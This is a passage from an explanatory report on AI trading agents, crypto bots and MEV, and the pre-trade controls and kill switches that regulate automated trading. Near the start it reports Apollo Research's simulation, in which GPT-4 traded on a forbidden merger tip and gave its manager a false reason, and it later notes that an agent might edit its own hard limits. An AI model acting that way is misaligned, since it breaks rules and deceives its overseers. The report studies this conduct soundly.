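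Barton and colleagues also gave several of the strongest models the same 416 situations from the futures accounts and couldn't distinguish the quality of their decisions. This is the most direct evidence on whether a better model would have helped, and it suggests that one wouldn't have helped much in trades lasting a few hours, as most of these did. It doesn't show how a stronger model would do at other kinds of investing, such as reading company accounts and holding shares for a year.

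### The reasons an agent gives

In 2023 Apollo Research, a British AI-safety organisation, built a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a portfolio for a fictional firm that was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague passed on news of an unannounced merger. Its manager had told GPT-4 that trading on such information was forbidden, but in most runs it bought the shares anyway. When it reported the trade to the manager, it usually gave a different reason, such as market trends, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

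In 2025, Apollo's researchers reused the scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to get deceptive reports for testing a lie detector. Some of that model's reports also hid the tip, so more than one model could do this. The simulation can't show how often a model released in 2026 would hide it. Companies have changed how they train models since GPT-4, and a newer model may behave better or may recognise a famous test.

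An agent's explanation can also be a poor guide to its trades even when the agent isn't hiding anything. In Wang's main runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Yet when Wang removed every headline, average returns changed by only 0.3 percentage points, and the agents did no worse when they received another company's headlines. In 45% of the trades that opened a position, Barton and colleagues' futures agents stated how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position by force. Agents that did this calculation took positions of the same size as agents that didn't, and the exchange closed 5.8% of their positions, against 1.2% of the others.

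Given these findings, human approval is a weaker safeguard, because a customer who reads a sensible explanation and clicks "approve" may have learned little about why the agent proposed the trade. Hard limits on trade size don't depend on the explanation.

Inside information could reach a real agent without anyone sending a tip. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives the example of a finance director whose AI assistant can read board papers and sales forecasts. If the same assistant manages the director's investments, or shares a memory with the one that does, the information may influence a trade. British law forbids using inside information to deal directly or indirectly, so the director could break it without placing the trade personally.

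The article also shows how a fixed rule can hide a human decision. In its example, an executive tells an agent to keep shares in her employer at no more than 25% of a £1 million portfolio, and they are now at that limit. She learns that next week's results will be bad and moves £200,000 in cash from the portfolio to another account. The shares are now 31% of what remains, so the agent sells. Nobody gave an order to sell, but the executive used inside information to cause the sale. A vaguer instruction, to manage the holding "prudently", would leave more of the decision to the agent and make it harder to establish who decided what.

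### Agents with customers' money

Robinhood (2026) launched agentic trading on 27 May, for shares only at first. A customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a separate account. A Robinhood product manager told Fortune (2026) that the company's first AI products were for "early adopters" willing to bring their own tools. Robinhood later added agents that customers can set up inside its app.

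According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see the balances, positions and past orders in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can place trades only in the agentic account. It can trade without asking for confirmation if the customer tells it to. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as switched on by default. It also advertises a coming feature, Loops, that will let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

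An agentic account doesn't always give the agent much trading authority. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a particular share whenever it falls 2% in a day. The customer has chosen the share, the amount and the trigger, so the agent only carries out a rule. Another is to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. In that case the agent chooses the companies and, unless the customer reviews the orders, the amounts.

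The number of accounts has grown quickly. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) reports that Robinhood announced more than 150,000 accounts at its September conference. By 27 October, Robinhood (2026) reported about 200,000 customers, or 0.7% of those with money at the firm, and said they had traded over $1.6 billion since the launch.

The $1.6 billion traded by agentic accounts is a very small part of Robinhood's business. Its customers traded $992 billion of shares from July to September and another $325 billion in October, according to its monthly figures (Robinhood, 2026). If June was an average month, the total since the launch is about $1.65 trillion, and the agentic accounts did about 0.1% of it. Even if all their trading had happened between July and September, it would have been 0.16% of that quarter's volume. The $1.6 billion may also include options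 and cryptocurrencies, in which case their share of stock trading is even lower.

Robinhood's results don't give the amount of money in the accounts, but the trading figure, which comes to $8,000 per account, allows a rough estimate. If every agent had only bought shares and kept them, the accounts would hold about $1.6 billion of investments. If the agents had bought and sold everything once, the accounts would hold about $800 million at any one time, and if they had done so ten times, about $80 million. Any cash that the agents never invested would be additional.

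The agents look up information far more often than they trade. In September they used Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Their trading since May has averaged about $15 million a day, or roughly 50 cents per tool use.

The $1.6 billion is one of the few public figures close to the unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to measure. It overstates that spending at the one broker it covers, because it includes trades that customers approved and trades that followed rules they wrote themselves. It also leaves out the broker's competitors. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists several, including Public, which began offering agents in March, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which followed in June.

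Robinhood makes the customer responsible for everything the agent does. It doesn't supervise or audit the outside agents, and it warns customers that they could lose their entire investment. In June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about such products. According to Finder, the members were concerned that brokers could avoid their normal duties to protect investors by calling the agents third-party tools. They also asked whether the AI's developers could be held accountable.

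### Why banks and funds hold back

Large institutions are far more cautious, judging by the refusals that 凤凰网 reported in November from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater. The traders in St. Clair's article, published a week later, cited rogue agents and human relationships.

The worry about rogue agents is consistent with the evidence on conduct. A bank can't shift responsibility to its agent's maker when it answers to a regulator, or pass the loss to a customer who clicked through a warning. Its trades are also much larger, so an error that would empty one person's $8,000 account could threaten the bank if it happened in the bank's own portfolio. Relationships matter most in markets where dealers still negotiate, such as large blocks of bonds, and much less in the shares that retail agents buy.

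Banks would also depend on a few outside suppliers. 凤凰网 reports that other companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered most important, and that a faulty software update could affect several institutions at once. A bank that rents a language model may have to retest its agent whenever the supplier replaces the model, whereas it can decide when to change a forecasting model it built itself.

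The performance results give banks little reason to accept these risks. A fund could match an agent without alpha more cheaply by holding an index fund and some cash. That could change if a stronger model showed a lasting advantage, but by the arithmetic above, even a very good agent would need years of live results to prove it. A firm might not wait that long if its competitors seemed to be making money with agents.

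The refusals also seem to apply only to AI acting alone, so they don't rule out agents whose proposals people routinely approve, or the machine-learning forecasts that many automated orders already use. Some smaller firms, such as the hedge fund Abundance, do let language-model agents choose their trades.

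## Bots and autonomous agents in cryptocurrency markets

In cryptocurrency markets, a program can hold money and trade without a bank or a broker. Bots have traded this way for years, and they now place most of the trades on the prediction market Polymarket. AI agents have achieved much less. In the most detailed study of agents with their own funds, the richest agent's holdings peaked at about $23 million and had fallen below $140,000 by November 2025.

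### Pools and pending trades

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep together. Anyone can create an address on it, and whoever has that address's private key, a secret number, can spend the money held there. The network checks only that the payment was signed with the key, so a program with the key can spend as freely as a person. A wallet is software that stores keys and signs transactions.

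Centralised exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase hold their customers' assets and run order books. A decentralised exchange is itself a program on a blockchain, and many have no order book. Instead, investors deposit two currencies in a pool, and a formula sets the price. In the simplest kind of pool,

x × y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two currencies and k stays the same after every trade, apart from fees.

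Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. The price is then 2,000 USDC per ETH. If a trader pays in 100,000 USDC, the pool has 2,100,000 USDC and must keep 952.4 ETH, so the trader receives 47.6 ETH. The average price is 2,100 USDC per ETH, 5% above the starting price because of market impact.

A trade on Ethereum doesn't go through at once, because the network adds a block of transactions only every 12 seconds. A pending transaction traditionally waits in the mempool, a list that anyone can read. Traders called searchers run bots that look for pending transactions they can profit from. Searchers send their own transactions to builders, which assemble blocks and bid for the right to add the next one. The validator whose turn it is to propose a block takes the highest bid.

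Whoever arranges a block can make money from the arrangement. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions to include and in what order. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the research, write it as

MEV(s, A) = the largest value of profit(s, σ)

where s is the current state of the blockchain, A is the set of pending transactions and σ is any ordering of any selection from A. This is the theoretical maximum, and searchers collect less in practice. A trader calling himself pmcgoohan described the problem on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched.

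### A sandwich trade

In a sandwich attack, a searcher sees a victim's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells right after the victim buys. Suppose the victim is about to spend 100,000 USDC in the pool above, and the searcher spends 50,000 USDC first.

| Step | Pays | Receives | ETH in the pool afterwards | USDC in the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
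| Searcher buys | 50,000 USDC | 24.4 ETH | 975.6 | 2,050,000 |
| Victim buys | 100,000 USDC | 45.4 ETH | 930.2 | 2,150,000 |
| Searcher sells | 24.4 ETH | 54,930 USDC | 954.6 | 2,095,070 |

The searcher gains about 4,930 USDC before fees and payments to the builder. The victim gets 45.4 ETH instead of 47.6, or 4.7% less. The formula gives the result of all three trades in advance, so the searcher doesn't have to forecast anything.

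Victims can limit their losses by setting a minimum amount to receive. If this victim set the minimum 1% below the expected 47.6 ETH, the attack in the table would make the victim's purchase fail. To avoid that, the searcher could spend at most about 10,320 USDC on the first purchase and would gain about 1,050 USDC.

### Who keeps the profit

Other searchers can usually see the same pending trade. If a rival offers the builder $4,500 to include its version of the attack, the first searcher has to offer more and will keep less than $430. Builders also compete with each other, so they bid much of what they receive to validators.

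Searchers on Ethereum keep much less of the profit from an attack when more of them compete for it. The evidence comes from blocks that validators published too late and the network dropped, which revealed any private transactions inside. Some of these transactions then reached the public mempool, while others remained visible only to searchers who study dropped blocks. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, compared attacks on the two groups. Searchers paid 76% of their gross profit in fees when the transaction had become fully public, and the median attack made one cent, compared with 11% and $37.31 when it hadn't.

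The payments also depend on who owns the builder. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) studied searchers who buy on a decentralised exchange and sell on a centralised one, or the reverse, when prices differ. Over 19 months, 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million on $241.7 billion of trading, about 10 cents for every $100. They paid roughly $144 million of this to builders and kept $90 million. The two biggest searchers, Wintermute and SCP, each had close ties to a builder, so some of the $144 million probably stayed within the same business.

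### Private channels

Users can defend against sandwich attacks by sending trades privately to builders instead of through the public mempool. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of trades in Ethereum pools sent through the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026.

Private channels seem to help a great deal against sandwich attacks. Over those three years, Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.79 million such attacks on public Ethereum transactions and only 30,607 on private ones, though the private count is probably too low because it includes only bots that specialised in private trades. Attackers also had a harder time placing their trades close to private ones. In the public mempool they typically placed their two trades right next to the victim's, but on private trades the median gap was 58 transactions before the victim's trade and 131 after.

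Users still have to trust whoever carries their transaction. Some send trades to order-flow auctions, which show them to searchers who compete to trade just after the user and return part of the profit to the user. About 63% of the victims of attempted private attacks appeared in the records of at least one such auction. One service showed approved searchers the full transaction. Two others hid different details, but a searcher could recover them by matching the two feeds. These findings don't prove that the attacker learned of any particular trade from an auction.

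Solana, another blockchain, has no public mempool but had far more attacks, 28 million in the same three years. Heimbach and colleagues traced many of the early attacks to some of the validators and the later ones mostly to particular trading applications. Arbitrum and Monad, two other blockchains with designs similar to those under attack, had no persistent attackers.

### How much searchers earn

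Nobody has a reliable total for MEV because researchers can count only the strategies they know how to detect. Mancino and Sevim cite an estimate of about $675 million for arbitrage and sandwich attacks on Ethereum before September 2022. The best recent figures each cover only one strategy.

| Strategy | Period | Who earned it | Before fees or builder payments | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between centralised exchanges and Ethereum pools | Aug 2023–Mar 2025 | 19 searchers | $233.8 million | About $90 million |
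| Sandwiches on Solana | Jul 2023–Jun 2026 | 8,631 bots | $383.4 million | $345.2 million |
| Sandwiches on private Ethereum trades | Jul 2023–Jun 2026 | 7 bots | $622,000 | $255,000 |
| Sandwiches on Tron | Jul 2023–Jun 2026 | 12 bots | $901,000 | $643,000 |

The first row comes from Wu and colleagues and the rest from Heimbach and colleagues. Wu and colleagues couldn't see trades on centralised exchanges, so they estimated each searcher's selling price from the market price about a second later. They consider the result an upper bound for these searchers because it ignores how those sales would move the price.

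On Ethereum, three searchers made 73% of the arbitrage revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. One bot carried out 55% of the public sandwich attacks, and code and timing suggest that a single owner ran all seven bots that specialised in private trades. Block building is also concentrated on BNB Smart Chain, where a small group of builders made 87% of builder-produced blocks, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

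### Bots' share of trading

No known public dataset supports a figure for the share of all cryptocurrency trading done by bots, though bot sellers and cryptocurrency websites often claim it is 70% or 80%. Centralised exchanges could count the orders that arrive through their programming interfaces, but outsiders can't. Even that count would include orders that people chose themselves and placed using trading software.

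Trades on decentralised exchanges are public, but an address doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it. Researchers infer this from behaviour, and so far they have mostly measured particular strategies. For example, Wu and colleagues cite research that found arbitrage between decentralised and centralised exchanges often takes up less than 2% of the space in Ethereum's blocks but contributes more than 15% of their value, though neither figure is a share of trading volume.

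Some of the volume is fake. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) classifies bots whose code is public, including 21 that buy and sell to inflate volume. A high bot share in a small currency could therefore mainly reflect someone's effort to make it look popular.

Most searchers appear to run handwritten strategies. A sandwich bot can calculate the best size for its trades with algebra, and researchers have produced a machine-checked proof of the optimal attack. The other common types in *Demystifying Solana Bots*, such as arbitrage bots and bots that copy another wallet's trades, can also run on short lists of rules. But the study classifies bots by what they do, so some could contain a learned model, and owners of very profitable bots have little reason to publish their code.

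Learned models are more likely to be used in arbitrage with centralised exchanges. The searcher has to predict the price it will get when it sells a second later, much as a market maker does, and Dutch trading firms use machine learning for most such forecasts. This is only indirect evidence, because neither Wintermute nor SCP is known to have published how much of its blockchain trading depends on learned models.

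### AI agents with wallets

An AI agent can have its own wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes AgentKit, a set of Coinbase tools that lets agents manage wallets and put new programs on a blockchain. In 2026, Coinbase and Binance launched more tools for agents. If an agent trades through an account at such an exchange, the company can still block it.

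An agent with its own wallet doesn't need an exchange's permission, but people can usually stop it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments but doesn't make the agent autonomous, because administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. The developer can also change the agent's instructions or replace its model, and anyone with a copy of the wallet's key can take the money. If the agent holds USDC, the issuer can freeze those tokens. An agent that had the only copy of its key and paid for its own servers would be harder to stop, but none of the agents below is known to work that way.

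*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined how much trading AI investment agents do. All three researchers work for firms that invest in or develop cryptocurrencies, so they have no obvious reason to understate how much the agents trade. They found 1,035 projects that presented themselves as AI investment agents and examined ten of the most prominent. Only three of the ten traded with pooled money, while five gave advice or simulated trades and two moved customers' money among products that pay interest or similar returns.

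Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm that the AI made the decisions even for the three that traded. A blockchain records that a wallet bought something, but the record looks the same whether the agent chose the purchase or its developer signed the transaction by hand.

The table gives the money in the five projects with a public figure on 30 November 2025.

| Project | What its agents do | Money |
|---|---|---|
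| Giza | Move customers' savings between products | $6.9 million |
| Eliza (formerly ai16z) | Trade with a shared treasury | $138,957 |
| Alpha Arena | Trade in the live contest described earlier | $42,400 |
| Truth Terminal | Posts trading ideas | $17,485 |
| AIXBT | Posts trading ideas | $3,393 |

Giza's total covers about 30,000 agents, so the average agent managed $230. Eliza's treasury peaked at $23 million. Yu and colleagues also list nine other treasuries, whose peaks bring the total to only $27 million, and the peaks came on different days. All ten treasuries held some of their money in very small currencies that would have been hard to sell at the listed price.

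Reports that AI agents are worth billions usually count the market value of the tokens that many projects sell under their agent's name. Eliza's token reached a market value of $2.7 billion, almost 120 times the most its treasury ever held, and that value belonged to the people who owned the token. Owners of agent tokens did badly as a group. Across 11 projects, 925,323 wallets had lost a total of $191.7 million by February 2026, while the top 1% of the winners took 81% of all the gains.

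The treasuries themselves show a combined profit of $34.3 million over the same period, but this is poor evidence of trading skill. The method counts every fall in a wallet's balance, including a transfer to another wallet, as a sale at that day's price, and every rise as a purchase. It therefore can't separate good trades from gifts and withdrawals, or show where Eliza's $23 million went. Eliza's developers told Yu and colleagues that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

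Agents with public wallets are at a further disadvantage because searchers can watch them. An agent that regularly buys small currencies from pools makes the kind of trade that sandwich bots target.

### Prediction markets

On Polymarket, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Every trade is recorded on a public blockchain, which allows a much better count of bots than on most exchanges. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) covers 1.65 billion trades between September 2025 and August 2026. The report counts a wallet as machine-run if the wallet placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders that month.

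Only 0.5% of wallets met this test, but they placed 63% of the trades. Because their trades were small, they accounted for 28% of the money traded. In August their share of the money was 31%, and trades with a bot on at least one side made up 49%. The test misses any bot that rests or trades slowly, so the true shares are probably higher.

Bots are most active where speed matters. Their share of the money was 55% in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, and 16% when more than a week remained. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis for the data company Dune, used a different test to identify automated addresses, based on the number and timing of trades. These addresses made up 55% of volume in markets lasting five minutes, 62% in those lasting 15 minutes and 31% in those lasting four hours or more.

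The bots didn't make money as a group, at least in the nine days in August for which Bitquery worked out results.

| Wallets | Number | Before fees | After fees | Finished ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-run | 3,362 | −$0.47 million | −$2.82 million | 34.4% |
| Everyone else | 84,417 | +$0.77 million | −$3.86 million | 37.8% |

Bitquery doesn't mention the rebates Polymarket pays from its fees to traders who quote prices, which could have reduced the bots' losses. Armani put these rebates at 20–25% of fees early in the year. At 25%, they would have come to about $1.7 million over the nine days, so the bots would still have lost about $1.1 million even if they had received all of it. But nine days is a short period, and some individual bots made a lot of money.

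Frequent traders seem to do better on Kalshi, an American prediction exchange. In its election markets, people with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users and 79% of volume, and earned 1.5% on the money they traded, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Every group that traded less lost money. Many of the heavy traders may use bots, but the number of trades doesn't prove it. Losing traders are also more likely to give up before their 5,000th trade, which makes heavy trading look more profitable.

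Bitquery's test doesn't distinguish a simple script from a language model, and claims about AI agents on Polymarket are much less well supported than the count of bots. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, rightly objects to a popular claim that 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets are bots, since a list of winners leaves out the bots that lost. But it prefers a comparison of win rates, 37% against 10%, that relies on figures from Valory, the company behind one of the agents. In Bitquery's August data, the bots did slightly worse than everyone else.

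More agents will probably start trading. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers' agents trade on the prediction market Kalshi, as Grigera Naón reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026).

### Open access and AI wealth

Cryptocurrency markets are a useful test of the wealth view because an AI can trade there from its own wallet without a broker, an employer or proof of identity. If lack of access were the main thing keeping AI systems from getting rich, some should have gotten rich there first, but none is publicly known to have done so. The known AI treasuries were small even at their peak, and most of the money in them came from people who bought tokens.

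The money that bots earn goes mainly to the people and firms that run them, and it is modest by the standards of large trading firms. The 19 arbitrage searchers together kept less than $60 million a year, and all the sandwich bots on Solana kept about $115 million, while XTX Markets alone made £1.28 billion in a year. A program that took over either business would earn about as much as a profitable small firm.

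A successful AI trader could have gone unnoticed, because it would have no reason to announce itself and a blockchain doesn't show whether a rich wallet belongs to a person, a company or an agent. Language-model agents have had wallets for only about two years, and the best-documented ones used models that newer models have since replaced. The evidence that open access hasn't made the known agents rich is therefore much stronger than the evidence that no unknown agent is rich.

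## Limits, pre-trade checks and kill switches

Orders to American and European exchanges pass through automatic checks that can block them, whether they come from a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent. These checks can limit the damage from a firm's faulty program if they are set well. But firms choose many of the limits themselves, and a foolish trade can still pass checks on its size and price.

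### One order through the checks

Suppose a fund's program is about to send an order to buy 50,000 shares at $40 each, for $2 million. The fund's own software checks the order before it goes out. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists five pre-trade controls that EU rules require of firms trading by algorithm. A price collar rejects an order priced too far from the market. A second control caps the value of an order, and a third caps the number of shares in it. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the program can send in a given time, and a throttle stops a strategy that has repeated itself too often. Many firms also limit their total position and their losses.

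The order then goes to a broker, which in the US must run its own checks. Under the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), a broker's controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds, according to Mondaq. The rule was adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2011. These checks also apply to orders from an AI agent at a retail broker, because those orders can reach an exchange only through a firm that the rule covers.

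Exchanges have limits too. A large American company's shares normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes. Exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a trader's open orders and stop new ones. *RTS 7* (2015), a draft of the EU standard for trading venues, calls for both venues and their members to have them.

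The table shows how invented but plausible limits would deal with the fund's order and with two errors. In each case the fund starts with no shares.

| Check | Limit | Intended order: 50,000 shares | Typing error: 5 million shares | Looping program: 10,000 orders of 500 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's order size | 100,000 shares | Passes | Blocked | Every order passes |
| Firm's price collar | Within 3% of the last price | Passes | Passes | Passes |
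| Firm's message limit | 50 orders a second | Passes | Passes | Slows the loop to 200 seconds |
| Firm's position limit | $20 million | Passes | Blocked | Blocks all orders after the first 1,000 |
| Broker's capital threshold | $50 million | Passes | Blocked | Would block all orders after the first 2,500 |

The typing error fails the first test. The loop's orders add up to just as many shares, but each one looks ordinary, so only a limit on the running total can stop it. With these limits, the fund would buy $20 million of shares in 20 seconds before its position limit took effect. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders.

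After a futures trade, a clearing house steps in between the buyer and the seller and guarantees the contract to both. To protect itself, it requires a deposit, called margin, which the trader pays through a broker. If a contract worth $250,000 needs $15,000 of margin, a trader with $1.5 million can hold at most 100 contracts, worth $25 million. A 2% fall in the price then costs $500,000, and if the trader doesn't replace that money quickly, the broker can close the position. Because the limit depends on how much money the trader has, a program that doubles its money can also double its position.

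Losses can exceed a loss limit. A firm might stop a program from trading once it has lost $500,000, but the firm still holds whatever the program bought. If it holds $20 million of shares and they open 10% lower the next morning, the firm loses another $2 million.

### The European rules

The EU's detailed requirements are in RTS 6, the technical standard that became the 2017 Commission regulation described in the opening section. Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. They must also show that their systems could handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Every year they must assess their own compliance and have senior managers approve the result. While an algorithm runs, its trader and an independent risk team must both monitor it. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent enough to do the risk team's monitoring.

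*RTS 6* (2015), an earlier draft of the standard, describes the kill function as letting a firm withdraw some or all of its orders. A firm that wants to withdraw only one algorithm's orders needs records of which orders that algorithm sent.

ESMA distinguishes between soft blocks, which warn a trader but can be overridden, and hard blocks, which reject the order. A trader must not be able to get around a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order. The firm's risk and compliance staff must be involved in any change to a hard block. EU rules require hard blocks but not soft ones, which ESMA strongly recommends.

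A firm can't pass these duties to a supplier. A firm that rents an algorithm remains responsible for testing it and must be able to shut it off without the supplier's consent. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must apply separate controls that only the broker can change. This seems especially useful for controlling AI agents. ESMA suggests writing hard limits into an algorithm's code where possible, but an agent that can edit code might be able to change those limits. To change limits on the broker's computers, it would have to break into them.

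The rules also let each firm set its own hard limits, based on its appetite for risk and the markets it trades in. Under the RTS 7 draft, an exchange can accept a member's declaration that it has tested an algorithm, without assessing whether the test was adequate.

The RTS 6 draft also exempts algorithms from testing if they make only the investment decision and a person executes the order by non-automated means. The fund manager in the opening section, who types in whatever shares a model selects, would be using such an algorithm. The model could direct billions of dollars without undergoing the tests required for a program that only splits orders into smaller ones.

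### Regulation AT and the American futures rules

The CFTC once planned something closer to the European approach. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required risk controls at trading firms, their brokers and exchanges. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time, even though they held no customers' money. They would also have had to hand over their source code on request, without a subpoena.

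The industry objected to nearly all of this, especially the source code. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a revised version with two levels of control instead of three, but firms still called it too prescriptive and said its benefits didn't justify its costs. The agency dropped the plan by three votes to two in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while computers and markets moved on. He also rejected its assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading, since a person can cause a disruption with a mistyped order. In its place he proposed three principles for exchanges, which the CFTC adopted that December:

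- An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order.
- It must tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for these purposes. Tarbert conceded that this approach works only if the regulator checks and enforces compliance. Brian Quintenz, another commissioner who supported the principles, believed that every exchange already had suitable controls. If he was right, the principles may have changed little in practice.

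The main difference from Europe is that the EU standard requires each trading firm to test and review its own algorithms, while the American principles apply to exchanges, which see a firm's orders but not the program that produced them. The source code requirement might not have helped the CFTC much with learned models. The code shows how the firm trained the model, but the model's behaviour depends on the numbers fitted during training, so the CFTC would have needed those too, and probably the training data.

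### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a large American broker and market maker. On 1 August 2012 an error in its order router, a rule-based system called SMARS, nearly destroyed the firm.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's summary of the case, reports that Knight had updated the router's code, but a technician didn't copy the new version to one of the servers and nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete, but Knight had earlier moved the function that counted completed trades and never retested the code. That morning, orders eligible for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered the defect. The router then couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

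Knight's router was handling 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, that would be about $10 million a minute.

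The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would not have helped. Advisor.ca lists some checks that would have helped. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the error almost at once. Its financial controls couldn't stop orders that took the firm past its capital threshold, and it hadn't connected the account receiving the trades to automatic controls on the firm's exposure. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that Knight had no control to halt a system that was behaving abnormally.

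Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent employees emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The market access rule had been in force for about a year by then. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm, so fear of losses is probably a stronger incentive for trading firms than fear of a fine.

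### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered the order wrongly and created a basket worth $444 billion. An execution algorithm then acted on the order.

| Stage, according to the FCA | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
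| Sent to an execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The controls blocked 57% of the basket, but the remaining 43% was still over 3,000 times the intended sale. No control rejected the basket as a whole. The trader got pop-up alerts but could override them (Financial Institutions News, *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls*, 2024), so they were only soft blocks in ESMA's terms.

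The algorithm was designed to spread its selling over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader cancelled the order. This slow schedule was meant to reduce market impact, but it also prevented much of the unintended selling that a hard block should have stopped. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as it had intended, on exchanges across Europe. The unintended sales came to more than $1.3 billion, even though the algorithm had no authority to choose what to sell.

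The fines came two years later and covered failings from April 2018 to May 2022. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a fine of £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, added £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. ESMA's 2026 briefing draws on a review of pre-trade controls that European supervisors began after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022.

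Rules required both Knight and Citigroup to have working controls, and each had some. Their failures are good evidence that a legal duty to have a limit doesn't guarantee a limit that works. Neither failure involved machine learning, so they provide little evidence about whether learned models fail more often than other programs.

### What a limit can't judge

Suppose a fund's program is allowed to lose up to $50,000 a day and loses $20,000 every day. After 250 trading days it has lost $5 million without triggering a check. A person would have to look at the results and conclude that the strategy was bad.

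Limits are no better at detecting misconduct. Spoofing can consist of small orders at reasonable prices. In Apollo Research's simulation, GPT-4 bought shares on an illegal tip, and a real order of that kind would pass every check in the table above because an order does not include the reason for it. Firms and exchanges look for market abuse separately by monitoring trading patterns, mostly after the trades.

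Firms can also loosen their limits over time, as the control view predicts. A firm whose model has made money for a year has good reason to raise the model's position limit, and a competitor may then raise its own to keep up. ESMA expects firms to record how often their pre-trade controls block an order. These records could show whether the limits still restrict anything, but no regulator is known to have published such figures. There is good evidence that limits exist, but much less on how tightly they restrict the programs that choose trades.

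### Proposals for AI

ESMA's non-binding briefing applies existing rules to AI. It reports that some firms generate trading signals with deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI, and that conventional algorithms then turn the signals into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". ESMA gives no numbers, but this is confirmation from a supervisor that learned models can in effect choose trades without anyone approving them. ESMA wants firms to set their pre-trade controls with the full range of possible signals in mind. For example, a firm whose model might suddenly switch from buying to selling should set limits that account for that case as well as for ordinary trading.

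Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, because the rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Explaining this could be difficult for a market maker whose model combines a thousand inputs. The EU's AI Act adds little here because it doesn't currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year.

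The Bank of England is considering more drastic guardrails. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something similar to circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank could use its simulations of herding to explore this, and to explore whether developers can build public policy aims into an agent's objectives so that it might, for instance, avoid selling into a collapsing market.

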